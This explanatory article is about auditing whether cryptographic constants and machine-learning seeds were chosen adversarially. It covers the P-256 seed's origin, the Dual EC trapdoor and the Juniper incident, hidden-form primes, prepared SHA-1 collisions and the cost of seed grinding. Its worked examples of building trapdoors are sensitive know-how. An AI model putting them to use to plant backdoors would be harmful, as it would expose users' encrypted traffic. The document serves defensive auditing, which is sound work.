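# Verifying that random seeds and constants in cryptography and machine learning were not chosen adversarially

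## What is checked, and why a random-looking number can be a choice

The published seed of P-256, an elliptic curve that much of the web relies on for digital signatures, is the 160-bit number C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90 (in hexadecimal). The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the seed and the curve in its 2000 signature standard, and NIST's *Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (2023) still recommends the older prime-field curves, including P-256, for U.S. government use. The seed came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), gave no explanation for it. How could a reader of the standard know that nobody had picked this number for a purpose?

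Cryptography depends on many such numbers. A constant is a fixed public number that a designer writes into an algorithm or standard and that all its users share. Often almost any value would work, as long as it has no obvious pattern, so a reader who sees only the value cannot tell why the designer chose it over the others. The designer could have chosen it to create a backdoor, a hidden property that gives an advantage to whoever knows of it. In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic answered the question of where the P-256 seed came from by tracing it to a stock random-number routine started from a computer's clock. The question remains for any constant that nobody has traced, and it also arises in machine learning, where a researcher types an arbitrary number into a training program and reports the result.

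### Hashes, generators, curves and training runs

A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output. The same input always gives the same output, a small change to the input gives an unrelated-looking output, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. SHA-1, the hash function used in the P-256 procedure, produces 160-bit outputs.

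A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that expands a short starting value, called a seed, into a long random-looking sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so all the unpredictability comes from the seed. Heninger (2025), in the applied cryptography lecture slides *CSE 207B*, quotes John von Neumann's remark that anyone who considers arithmetical methods of producing random digits is "in a state of sin". Standards writers also use "seed" for a number that is hashed to produce a single parameter, as the P-256 seed is.

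An elliptic curve, here, is the set of solutions of an equation y² = x³ + ax + b in which x and y are remainders modulo a large prime p. A simple rule adds two points to give a third. Starting from a public point P, a computer can quickly find kP, which is P added to itself k times, even when k has 77 digits. Recovering k from P and kP is the discrete logarithm problem, and the system's security depends on that problem being hard. To agree on a key, Alice picks a secret k and sends kP, Bob picks a secret m and sends mP, and both can then compute kmP. An eavesdropper sees only kP and mP. The best general method known for recovering k takes about 0.886√ℓ additions, where ℓ is the number of distinct multiples of P. For a 256-bit curve, that is nearly 2^128 additions.

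Some curves are much weaker than this. For instance, the discrete logarithm is easy to compute on a curve with exactly p points, so standards exclude such curves. In the NIST curves over prime fields, a is always −3 and the designers fixed p for each size, so candidates of the same size differ only in b. The standard derives b from the SHA-1 hash of the seed.

Training a neural network uses random numbers in several ways. The program draws random starting values, called the initialisation, for the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It shuffles the order of the training examples. Many programs also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. All these numbers normally come from pseudorandom generators, and a single seed can determine them all. Two runs that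 differ only in the seed end with different weights and, usually, slightly different accuracy.

### Constructing a value and searching for one

A dishonest designer can begin with a secret and build the public value around it. One example is Dual EC, a pseudorandom generator that the NSA created and NIST standardised in 2005. Its specification contains two curve points, P and Q, which look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know of a secret relation between them. At each step the generator holds a secret number s, outputs 30 of the 32 bytes of the x-coordinate of sQ, and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number. If the designer chose a number d first and set P = dQ, an observer who knows d can guess the two missing bytes, recover the point sQ, multiply it by d to get sP, and predict the generator's later output. The number d is a trapdoor, meaning a secret that is created together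 with a public value and makes a hard computation on that value easy. According to Heninger, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly demonstrated that this was possible in 2007, and NIST removed Dual EC from its list in 2015.

A designer can also construct curve coefficients if the rules allow simply announcing them. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, a technical paper written as a satirical manual for saboteurs, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) started from a value of the coefficient b that repeats the hexadecimal string 5AFEBADA55EC and kept adding one until the curve passed every public security check. This took 1,131 steps and 78 minutes on a single processor core. They had no secret weakness to plant, so the visible string stands in for one. The reviewers in this scenario check only the finished curve, so they would accept it.

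The other method is to search. The designer draws innocent-looking values one at a time, tests each for the wanted property and publishes the first that has it. When the values are seeds, this is called seed grinding. The designer only has to recognise the property, not know how to build it into a number. Someone training a model can cheat by either method, by constructing initial weights around a secret or by running many seeds and reporting one.

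Hashing the seed makes it hard to construct a weak curve deliberately. A designer who has worked out a weak coefficient b must find a seed whose hash yields it, which a good hash function makes impractical. Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds* relays a comment that the thinking at the time was that SHA-1 would destroy any structure in the seed, so the NSA could not have selected a weak one. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* contrasts the NIST seeds, which are only inputs to a hash, with the points in Dual EC, which work like keys.

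The hash does almost nothing to prevent searching. The designer computes forwards from seed to hash to curve, tests the curve, and tries another seed if the test fails, so nobody ever has to invert the hash. Certicom, a company that publishes curve standards, claimed in 2010 that seeds of this kind rule out trapdoors and make a curve extremely unlikely to fall to future special-purpose attacks. The argument has some force for trapdoors that a designer must construct, but it fails for a weakness that the designer already knows and can search for. Bernstein and his co-authors, who publish their curves as the BADA55 Research Team, point out that checking such a curve verifies only a hash computation, and that the check would succeed even if the seed had involved no randomness.

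The researchers also searched for a curve whose coefficient b begins with the digits BADA55EC, their stand-in for a weakness. Only one in 2^32 values begins this way, and they also required the curve to meet strict public security criteria. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found a 256-bit curve that qualified within seven hours. They made the search easier by replacing SHA-1 and NIST's formula with a newer hash function and the plain rule that b equals the hash, but a designer could defend both changes as improvements.

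Discarded seeds are not in themselves evidence of cheating, because honest designers also have to try many seeds. Standards generally favour curves whose number of points is prime or nearly so. Bernstein and colleagues counted the points on a million curves and found that only 0.37 per cent had a prime number, so an honest designer must go through hundreds of seeds to find a usable one. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the procedure and confirmed that the P-256 seed was the 1,842nd candidate in its run. Readers can't tell from a published seed whether its author stopped at the first acceptable curve or went on to the thousandth.

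### What a search costs

Let ε be the fraction of acceptable candidates that have the property the designer wants. Each independent try succeeds with probability ε, so the designer needs 1/ε tries on average. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is about 63 per cent when n = 1/ε and 99 per cent when n = 4.6/ε. If one candidate in a million has the property, the designer needs about a million tries, or roughly 2^20.

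If only a fraction δ of raw candidates pass the public checks, each raw try succeeds with probability δε and the average rises to 1/(δε). Bernstein and colleagues estimate δ at about 2^−15 for their strictest criteria, which require a prime number of points both on the curve and on its "twist", a companion curve that attackers can exploit in careless implementations. Their search should then have needed about 2^32 × 2^15 = 2^47 hashes. Each of the 41 cards computed 170 million hashes a second, and at that speed 2^47 hashes take 5.6 hours, close to the time they report. The same arithmetic gives the cost of rarer and commoner properties:

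| Share of acceptable curves with the property | In bits, log₂(1/ε) | Expected hashes at δ = 2^−15 | Hashing time on the 41 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 20 | 3.3 × 10^10 | 5 seconds |
| One in 2^32 | 32 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 5.6 hours |
| One in 10^12 | 40 | 3.3 × 10^16 | 54 days |
| One in 2^60 | 60 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 170,000 years |

These times cover hashing alone. The designer must also count points on the surviving curves and test for the secret weakness, which could be slow. Even so, the BADA55 Research Team call a search for a one-in-10^12 weakness feasible. The hash does protect against weaknesses far rarer than those in the last row. Curves with exactly p points, the weak kind mentioned above, make up less than one in 2^100 of all curves at 224 bits, so no search would find one.

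Experts disagree about whether a real weakness could be common enough to search for and still unknown to the public. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that it could not, at least for the NIST curves, because researchers who had studied curves for years would hardly have missed so large a class of weak ones. Valsorda agrees. The search arithmetic cannot settle the question. Their view is a judgement about the history of research, and it gets stronger each year that nobody finds such a class.

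Besides computing power, a designer is limited by the number of different values that reviewers would have accepted. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the designer's freedom in bits, so a choice among 16 acceptable values gives 4 bits. When a designer makes separate choices, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add. For example, 16 possible hash functions and 8 possible starting constants allow 128 procedures, or 7 bits. With F bits of freedom, a designer can try 2^F values and expect to find one with a property whose share ε is about 2^−F or larger. Reviewers can count this freedom without knowing what the property might be. Even a nothing-up-my-sleeve number, a constant from a familiar source such as the digits of pi, leaves some freedom, because somebody chose the source.

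When reviewers accepted any seed for P-256, a dishonest designer had 2^160 to choose from. About 150 bits of freedom remained even after excluding the unusable seeds, so only computing power limited the search. If the seed has to come from a clock reading, the number of choices becomes the limit. Valsorda assumes the NSA could have used any second of 1997 and 1998, which is about 2^26 possibilities, and any of the first 16 acceptable curves after it, for a total of "barely 30 bits". That would be enough to find a curve with a one-in-a-billion property, but not one much rarer.

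In machine learning, a 32-bit seed has about four billion possible values, but a trainer who wants a particular final accuracy must do all or much of a training run to test each one. Searching for a property of the initial weights takes far less computation, because drawing new weights takes almost none.

### Why randomness tests do not answer the question

A statistical randomness test measures some feature of a sequence, such as the share of ones or the lengths of runs, and compares it with what fair coin tosses would give. The P-256 seed does well on the simplest test, which counts ones. It has 76 ones in 160 bits, while coin tosses would give an average of 80 with a standard deviation of about 6. Yet a deterministic routine produced the seed, and anyone who knows the starting time can reproduce it.

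A randomness test examines only the number, but the suspicion is about how someone chose it. A fair source produces every 160-bit string with the same probability, so no single string can show that it came from a fair source. According to Heninger's slides, testing for randomness "is theoretically impossible", and engineers do as well as they can. Their tests are still useful for finding a faulty device that produces millions of biased bits, but one short constant provides very little to measure.

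A designer can easily find a seed that has a wanted property and passes the tests. If the property is unrelated to the balance of ones and zeros, the first seed that has it will look as random as any other. If that seed fails a test, the designer can discard it and keep searching. Tests that reject one honest value in a hundred make the search about one per cent longer. Deliberately chosen points in Dual EC are no easier to detect, since a multiple of a point looks like any other point.

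Failing a randomness test is equally weak evidence of motive. SHA-1 starts from an obviously non-random value that runs through the hexadecimal digits in order, and few people find that suspicious. Several of the other seeds that the NSA supplied for its curves had zeros at the top of every 32-bit block, a pattern with a one-in-5,810 chance of arising by accident, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). That pattern was a clue to the routine that generated the seeds, and knowing the routine made a deliberate choice less plausible.

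An auditor can take the more useful checks in this order:

1. Work out what a dishonest value would gain, and for whom.
2. Recompute the constant from its seed and trace the seed to its source.
3. Count the designer's freedom in bits.
4. Test the constant for hidden structure of the kinds that would matter.
5. Where a new value is needed, generate it in a way that lets nobody choose the result.
6. For a training run, list what the trainer could do with seeds and initial weights, then check the run's random numbers against its records.
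7. Look for signs that a reported result is the best of many seeds.
8. Write down the evidence so that somebody else can repeat the checks.

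## Working out what a dishonest value would gain

An auditor first assumes that an adversary chose the value, then asks what this would let the adversary do that nobody else could. The answer depends on how the system uses the value.

In elliptic-curve key agreement, a dishonest designer gains nothing by choosing the public base point P if the curve has a prime number of points. Any other possible base point P′ is then a multiple of P, so anyone who can find discrete logarithms to base P can find them to base P′ by computing two logarithms to base P and dividing. All base points are therefore equally strong, and the designer can't make discrete logarithms easier by choosing a particular one. In Dual EC, however, a designer who can choose the points P and Q gains a great deal.

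A trapdoor is the most valuable thing a designer can plant, because nobody can use it without the secret number, even if they know exactly how it works. A designer may instead pick a value from a weak class, a family of values for which the designer knows an attack, but anyone who rediscovers the attack can then use it too. Aumasson makes the same distinction in *Backdoors up my Sleeve*, noting that a backdoor can be more or less exclusive depending on whether the secret is an attack technique or a particular value.

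| Possible gain | What the designer keeps secret | Who else could use it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | A number created along with the public value | Only someone who obtains that number | The points P and Q in Dual EC |
| Weak class | An attack on a family of values | Anyone who discovers the attack | The coefficient b of a NIST curve, if such a class exists |
| Nothing useful | Nothing | Nobody | The base point in key agreement |

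### How Dual EC works, and what d reveals

Dual EC takes its output from the x-coordinate of sQ and its next state from the x-coordinate of sP, where s is the current secret state. To recover s from the output, an observer has to solve a discrete logarithm problem.

A small example shows how the designer can get around this. It uses whole numbers instead of curve points, with every result taken modulo 23, and raises a number to the power s instead of multiplying a point by s. With Q = 5, the designer picks d = 7 and publishes P = 5^7 = 17. A user starts the generator in state 9, so the output is 5^9 = 11 and the next state is 17^9 = 7. The designer sees only the output, 11, but can raise it to the power d to get 7, the next state.

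| User's secret state s | Output, 5^s | Next state, 17^s | Designer's calculation, output^7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 7 | 11^7 = 7 |
| 7 | 17 | 20 | 17^7 = 20 |
| 20 | 12 | 16 | 12^7 = 16 |

This works because the order of the two powers doesn't matter. (5^9)^7 equals (5^7)^9, which is 17^9. The designer learns the state after 9, though not 9 itself, and can then compute 17, 12 and all later outputs. An outsider could break this toy example by trying 22 exponents, but on a real curve only someone who knows d has a shortcut.

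The real generator also discards 16 bits of each x-coordinate, so the holder of d has to guess them. About half of the 2^16 possibilities are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. Each of the others belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), which lead to the same next state, so about 2^15 candidates remain. The attacker finds the right one by computing the next output from each candidate and comparing it with the real output.

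Shumow and Ferguson tested this attack and described the results in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, slides for a short conference talk in August 2007. They chose their own d, replaced the standard's Q with a matching one and tried to recover the generator's state. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify it. They stated that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They did not know how the designer had chosen Q, so they could not tell whether the designer knew d.

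A number d with P = dQ always exists, even for an honestly chosen Q, because P-256 has a prime number of points. If Q was chosen honestly, nobody knows d. An auditor therefore can't show that Q is safe by studying Q. Recovering d would settle the question, but that requires solving the discrete logarithm problem on which the curve's security rests.

An auditor can sometimes find this kind of risk by reading a system's security proof and noting which constants the proof assumes are random. Brown and Gjøsteen, in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90*, proved that the points Dual EC computes before truncation are indistinguishable from random points if two mathematical problems are hard and Q is random. They explained that Q's randomness matters for security because an adversary who knew d could recover the secret states. They recommended choosing Q verifiably at random, for instance from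 the output of a hash function.

Dual EC had a separate defect that statistical tests could detect. Dropping only 16 bits leaves the output slightly biased, and Brown and Gjøsteen estimated its statistical distance from truly random bits at about 1/641. This bias exists whether or not anyone knows d, so it isn't evidence of a trapdoor. Dropping many more bits would have dealt with both the bias and any trapdoor. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping half of each x-coordinate, which on P-256 would leave the holder of d with 2^128 possibilities to try.

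### The warnings and the alternative points

In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and co-author of the standard, had already asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces their email exchange. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the trapdoor. Johnson added that one could instead generate Q the way designers generate a standard base point, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

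Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom had worked out the attack by January 2005. They applied for a patent that covered both using the trapdoor and avoiding it. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported the problem that year to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which was preparing its own version of the standard. The NSA answered that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices with those points to qualify for certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

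NIST then added an appendix that explained how to generate alternative points. It was almost useless in practice, because NIST advised against using it and because a separate rule required the supplied points in any product certified under FIPS 140-2, the U.S. government's standard for cryptographic modules. That rule dated from a June 2004 draft, and nobody changed it when the appendix was added. A company that generated its own points, the safer procedure, could not get the certificate that government customers asked for.

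The certification rule affected what companies shipped. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) quotes the chairman of RSA Security, which sold cryptographic software, as saying that making Dual EC the default in many of its toolkits had allowed it to meet government certification requirements. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had also paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default. An auditor who finds an optional safe procedure in a standard should therefore check whether the certification rules allow its use, and which values products contain.

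After the 2007 talk, NIST told the security writer Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and kept Dual EC in the standard. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation, acknowledging that nobody had described where the default points came from, and removed the generator from the standard in 2015. Nobody has published the value of d, and the evidence that someone planted the trapdoor comes from leaked documents and the history of the standard.

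### What the trapdoor was worth in practice

A trapdoor is only useful if the attacker sees enough output. Checkoway and his co-authors measured this for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. When a connection opens, the server sends some random numbers unencrypted and uses others from the same generator to make its secret keys. An observer who holds d can try to work out the secret numbers from the visible ones.

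The researchers did not know the real d, so they put their own points into four TLS libraries and attacked the altered versions on a cluster with 16 processors. OpenSSL had a bug that stopped Dual EC from running, which they fixed first.

| Library and situation | Output bytes visible | Longest attack time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 31–60 | 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
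| Microsoft SChannel, several connections observed | 28 | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection observed | about 30 | 183 minutes |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number and counter known | 32 | 1 second |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number unknown | 32 | 83 minutes |

Attack times vary mostly because of missing bytes and unknown inputs. With 28 visible bytes, the attacker has to guess four, which leaves about 2^31 candidates instead of 2^15. OpenSSL mixes the time, a counter and the process ID into the generator before each request, and the attacker has to guess any of these that are unknown. Each further unknown bit of the counter doubles the 83 minutes. Even so, the attacks took little computation, and they also work on traffic recorded years earlier.

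Small changes elsewhere in a standard can make a trapdoor more or less useful. In the 2006 version of Dual EC, the generator mixed a user's extra input into the state s before multiplying the result by P. The holder of d could compute sP from the last output, but could not use it to compute the altered state times P, even knowing the input. NIST's March 2007 revision added a state update at the end of each request, which let the attacker compute the new state before applying a guessed input to it.

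The official purpose of the extra update was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and his co-authors argue that a simpler change would have done this without restoring the trapdoor. Their argument is a reason for suspicion, but none of the attacks measured in 2014 depended on the difference between the two versions.

A proposed TLS extension called Extended Random would have helped an attacker more. An NSA employee co-wrote the proposal in 2008 at the request of the U.S. Department of Defense. The extension made both sides of a connection send longer random numbers in the clear, which would have cut the typical work from 2^31 candidates to 2^15. It never became a standard, though RSA's BSAFE included it as an option. To assess how much a suspect constant would help an attacker, an auditor therefore has to count how many bytes of raw output the surrounding protocols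 reveal.

### The replaced point in Juniper's products

In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies used these devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic between sites. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what had happened by comparing dozens of versions of the software.

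Juniper had introduced Dual EC in October 2008 with a Q of its own. It later told customers that this point, together with a second generator that processed the output, protected them from the known problem. The second generator never ran in the default configuration because two parts of the program shared a loop counter, and the first part left it at a value that made the second part skip its work. As a result, raw Dual EC output went to the rest of the system.

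In the same release, the random numbers that the devices sent unencrypted when opening a VPN connection grew from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes from a single point, so the trapdoor would have been useless at the old length. After both changes, anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could decrypt VPN traffic. The researchers confirmed this by installing their own Q on a real device and decrypting its connections from recorded packets.

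In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and changed Q. The intruder also changed the answer that the generator's self-test expected, so the test still passed. The new Q allowed whoever knew its d, presumably the intruder, to decrypt the traffic, and stopped anyone who might have known the d for the old Q from doing so. Official releases contained the new Q for more than three years.

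No test of the output could have revealed the change, because the output of the altered versions looked the same as before to anyone without d. Certification did not help either, since the laboratory that evaluated ScreenOS did not notice that the second generator never ran.

Juniper first responded by restoring its old Q. As of 2018 it had not explained how it generated that point, and generating a point privately protects customers only if nobody kept d. Press coverage of the researchers' findings later led the company to commit to removing Dual EC. An auditor needs a record of how the designer produced the value and must also check that the shipped product contains the same value. A self-test is not enough for the second check if whoever replaces the constant can also replace the expected answer.

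### Primes with a hidden form

Diffie–Hellman key agreement also works without elliptic curves. Alice and Bob share a large prime p and a starting number g, exchange powers of g modulo p, and rely on the exponents being hard to recover. Many systems use the same p. If its designer could recover exponents with less computation than everyone else, the designer could read traffic from all those systems.

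The best general method for finding these exponents is the number field sieve. It needs two polynomials, f and g (this g is not the starting number), that share a root modulo p. It uses them to generate many whole numbers and keeps those that split entirely into small primes. Smaller coefficients give smaller numbers, which are more likely to split this way. Most primes have no pair of polynomials with exceptionally small coefficients, but a few do, and a faster version called the special number field sieve works on those.

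A dishonest designer chooses the polynomials first and computes the prime from them. For example, f = 3x² + x + 5 and g = 11x − 7 give

p = 3·7² + 7·11 + 5·11² = 829,

which is prime. The number 76 is a root of both polynomials modulo 829, since f(76) = 21 × 829 and g(76) = 829. Nobody would guess the two polynomials from seeing 829. (At this size the trick is pointless, because an attacker can try every exponent.)

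The sieve's running time grows roughly as exp(c·(ln p)^(1/3)·(ln ln p)^(2/3)), where c is about 1.92 for an ordinary prime and 1.53 for one of the special form. For 1024-bit primes, this makes the sieve about 250,000 times faster on the special form than on an ordinary prime, but this is only a rough guide because the formula leaves out lower-order terms.

In *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016), Fried, Gaudry and colleagues built a trapdoored 1024-bit prime and used the trapdoor. They chose an f of degree 6 with coefficients of at most 11 bits and a linear g with two 51-digit coefficients. Making the prime took the equivalent of 12 hours on a single processor core. The prime looks random and meets the usual size requirements for the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a U.S. signature standard that also works modulo a prime.

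Using the trapdoor took more work. The researchers used about 240 core-years to collect numbers that factor into small primes and about 145 core-years to solve the resulting system of equations. The two steps took a little over two months on academic computers. After that, each individual logarithm took 80 minutes. According to the estimates they cite, an adversary could do the computation for an ordinary prime of the same size by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on special hardware.

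The stages that need the most computation depend only on the prime, so a designer would have to complete them only once and could then attack any connection that used it. In 2015, researchers found that 37 per cent of the million most popular websites supported the same 1024-bit prime, which the Apache web server included without a seed. Fried and his co-authors do not claim that this prime, or any other in wide use, has a hidden trapdoor.

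An inspector who guessed f could check the guess quickly by finding its roots modulo p and testing whether one of them is a fraction with a small numerator and denominator. The designer makes guessing impractical by choosing f from a large enough set. In the 2016 experiment there were slightly more than 2^80 possible polynomials, and testing them all would take more computation than breaking the system by a general method. The designer must also make both coefficients of g large, because otherwise the leading or trailing digits of p reveal part of the structure. The researchers looked for a better way to expose the trapdoor and did not find one, but nobody has proved that none exists.

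In the early 1990s, experts thought such a trapdoor would be hard to hide. They were considering 512-bit primes and an early form of the sieve, which left a designer so few polynomials to choose from that an inspector could hope to search them. Longer primes and a better understanding of the method removed that limit. An auditor who relies on an old assurance that people could detect a trapdoor should check which sizes and methods it covered.

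A published seed does protect against this trapdoor. The U.S. signature standard includes a procedure that computes the prime from the hash of a seed, so a designer cannot choose the polynomials first and derive the prime from them. Searching for a seed that happens to produce a trapdoored prime would also fail. There are about 2^1013 primes of 1024 bits but fewer than 2^425 pairs of polynomials of the size used in the experiment, so less than one prime in 2^580 has the hidden form.

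Publishing the seed is optional, however, and most people don't. The OpenSSL tools that Fried and his co-authors examined did not print it by default. The primes in the internet standard RFC 5114 also came without seeds, and scans in 2016 found more than 900,000 TLS servers that used them. Java did include the seeds for its built-in primes, so anyone could repeat the calculation.

### Altered hash constants

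A hash function's constants can conceal a prepared collision, a pair of different inputs with the same hash. SHA-1 uses four 32-bit constants, which Aumasson points out are 2^30 times the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10, rounded down. In 2014 he, Ange Albertini and other researchers showed that a designer able to replace these constants could create a malicious version of SHA-1 with collisions prepared in advance.

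The designer of a hash function has an advantage over later attackers because the designer can adjust the constants and two inputs together until the inputs collide, and then publish the constants. A later attacker has to find two colliding inputs for constants that are already fixed.

With such a pair, the designer could ask a reviewer to approve and sign the harmless file, then substitute the harmful one. The signature would still be valid because it covers only the hash. The designer could also reuse one pair for many files, because SHA-1 processes its input in blocks. Once two inputs of equal length produce the same internal state, appending the same data to both leaves their hashes equal.

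The gain is narrower than in Dual EC. The designer has to supply the harmless file, because a prepared collision doesn't let them find a second file that matches somebody else's hash. Nor does it let them recover an input from its hash. Using the collision also creates evidence, since anyone who obtains both files can check that their hashes match.

The designer also has to persuade reviewers to accept the constants without an explanation, because four constants solved for in this way are very unlikely to be the square roots of small numbers. The real SHA-1 constants are derived from such square roots, so anyone with a calculator can recompute them. An auditor who meets a company's private variant of a standard hash function should therefore compare its constants with the published ones and ask for the reason behind every difference.

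### When only a generation record will do

If years of study turn up no sign of a suspected weak class, the class is less likely to exist. But such study provides no reassurance about Q in Dual EC, because the attack is already known and the open question is whether anyone knows the number d that it requires. Tests for hidden structure have exposed some weakened ciphers after the fact, but they can't show whether a single point was chosen dishonestly, because every point has a d. They also failed on the trapdoored prime, because nobody knows a practical way to search for the structure hidden in it.

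Where a trapdoor is possible, an auditor should accept the value only with a credible record of how the designer generated it. The record must let an outsider recompute the value by a method that would not have given the designer the trapdoor. The NSA's statement that it had produced P and Q in a secure, classified way doesn't meet this standard, because nobody outside the agency could repeat or check the procedure.

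Hashing a seed to get the value usually meets this condition, and it protects far better here than against weak classes. To cheat with a hashed Q, a designer would need a seed whose hash gives a point with a known d. The designer could prepare a long list of points with known multiples and try seeds until one hashed to a point on the list, but on a 256-bit curve that takes about 2^128 list entries and as many seeds. Even a seed of unknown origin is therefore strong evidence against a trapdoor.

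The record also has to cover every value that the trapdoor connects. If a designer hashes a seed to get Q but can still choose P, the designer can pick d afterwards and publish P = dQ. Certicom's 2005 patent application dealt with this by requiring a verifiable Q to come with a P that was either also verifiable or already established.

If no such record exists, the auditor should ask for a new value, since further tests on the old one cannot settle whether it was chosen honestly. For Dual EC, NIST could have generated a new Q from a hash and recommended it in place of the NSA's. Some systems need public values that cannot be made without creating a secret, so their designers use ceremonies in which several parties each hold and destroy part of the secret.

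## Recomputing a constant and tracing its seed: the NIST curves

A generation record needs to show how the constant was calculated from the seed and where the seed came from. NIST published the calculation for P-256 in 2000, but the account of the seed's origin was missing until October 2026.

### From the seed to the curve

The calculation follows X9.62, the ANSI standard for elliptic-curve signatures. For P-256 it has five steps:

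1. Compute the SHA-1 hash of the 160-bit seed and keep the last 95 bits.
2. Add 1 to the seed, treating it as a whole number, compute the SHA-1 hash of the result and keep all 160 bits.
3. Write the two pieces one after the other to get a 255-bit number c.
4. Find a number b such that b²c and −27 leave the same remainder modulo p. If there is no such b, reject the seed.
5. Count the points on the curve y² = x³ − 3x + b. If the number isn't prime, or the curve belongs to a known weak class, reject the seed.

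The procedure uses two hashes because one SHA-1 output is too short for a 256-bit curve. The −27 in step 4 is a³, since a is −3. The hash therefore fixes only the ratio of a³ to b², so the designer can still set a to −3, which makes adding points faster.

A small example with p = 23 shows how step 4 works. Modulo 23, −27 is the same as 19. If the hash gives c = 10, then b = 8 is a solution, because 8² × 10 = 640 = 27 × 23 + 19. So is b = 15, which is 23 − 8. The curve with b = 8 has 31 points and the one with b = 15 has 17, so both would pass a test for a prime number of points. If the hash gives c = 2, no b works and the designer has to try another seed, as happens for half of all values of c at any size of p. When a solution exists there are two, b and p − b, so a seed fixes b only up to its sign.

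An auditor can check a published curve with less work than the designer needed to find it. The auditor computes c from the seed and confirms that the published b satisfies the equation in step 4. For P-256, *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives b as a 77-digit decimal number beginning 41058363725. To check the published point count n without recounting, the auditor confirms that n is prime and that adding the base point to itself n times gives the curve's zero element. This means that the true count is a multiple of n. The true count always lies within 2√p of p + 1, and n is its only multiple in that range, so n is the true count.

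### What "verifiably random" meant

X9.62 describes curves made this way as generated "verifiably at random". The check proves that b came from the seed through SHA-1, which is strong evidence that nobody constructed b around a secret (see the section on Dual EC). It doesn't show that the seed was chosen at random.

Bernstein and colleagues describe the situation as a protocol in which a central authority, called Jerry, publishes a curve, a point and auxiliary data, such as the NIST seeds. The public then tests all three together. Jerry knows the test in advance, so he only has to produce a set that passes it.

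The seed also doesn't affect the other choices around the curve, so recomputing b doesn't check them. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* attributes several of them to the NSA, including the coordinates in which computers transmit points, the methods of computation and the signature algorithm.

### The joke phrase and the bounty

For years the best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who was said to have generated the seeds in 1997. In the version Anthropic quotes, he recalled a message like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably combined with a counter. He said a colleague, Bob Reiter, had written the code and didn't remember the details either. In another version, which Valsorda quotes from an acquaintance of Solinas, the seed was the SHA-1 hash of something like "Jerry deserves a raise." Solinas's computer had since been replaced or upgraded, and the phrase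 was lost. When the controversy began, he tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched.

Solinas died in early 2023. People had also sent freedom-of-information requests about the seeds to NIST and the NSA (linked in the notes to the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever). Later in 2023, Valsorda offered $12,288 for the phrases behind the five prime-field seeds, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. Half would go to the first person to find any one phrase and half to the first to find all five.

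Valsorda treated the task as password cracking. The designer would have had to try many hashes before finding a usable curve, so Valsorda assumed that each phrase contained a counter. He also considered that the designer might have hashed repeatedly, or hashed once and then kept adding 1. To cover the last case, he published about 12,000 target hashes. In every variant he assumed that the seeds were hashes of text, which turned out to be false.

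Finding a phrase would have improved the record of the seeds' origin, but a designer who wanted a particular curve could still have varied the wording of the joke. Valsorda acknowledged this when he announced the bounty.

### How large a secret weak class would have to be

Because experts didn't know where the seeds came from, they had to judge whether the NSA could have gained anything by choosing them. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, a 2015 paper by Koblitz and Menezes, assumes that the agency had full control over the seed. It argues that other researchers would have noticed a class of weak curves large enough for the NSA to find one by trying different seeds.

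A rough estimate for P-256 shows how large the secret class of weak curves must be. There are about 2^256 possible values of b, and roughly one in 270 gives a curve with a prime number of points, which leaves around 2^248 acceptable curves. Half of all seeds give no b, so a designer needs about 540 seeds, or 2^9, to find each acceptable curve. Somebody who tries 2^40 seeds can therefore choose among about 2^31 acceptable curves. For one of them to be weak, the secret class must contain about 2^217 curves. With 2^60 seeds, far more than anyone could plausibly have processed in 1997, it must still contain about 2^197.

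A class of that size could still be a tiny fraction of all curves, which is why sceptics still have doubts. Testing curves at random would be unlikely to reveal a weakness shared by one curve in a trillion, so researchers would have to discover it by understanding why those curves are weak.

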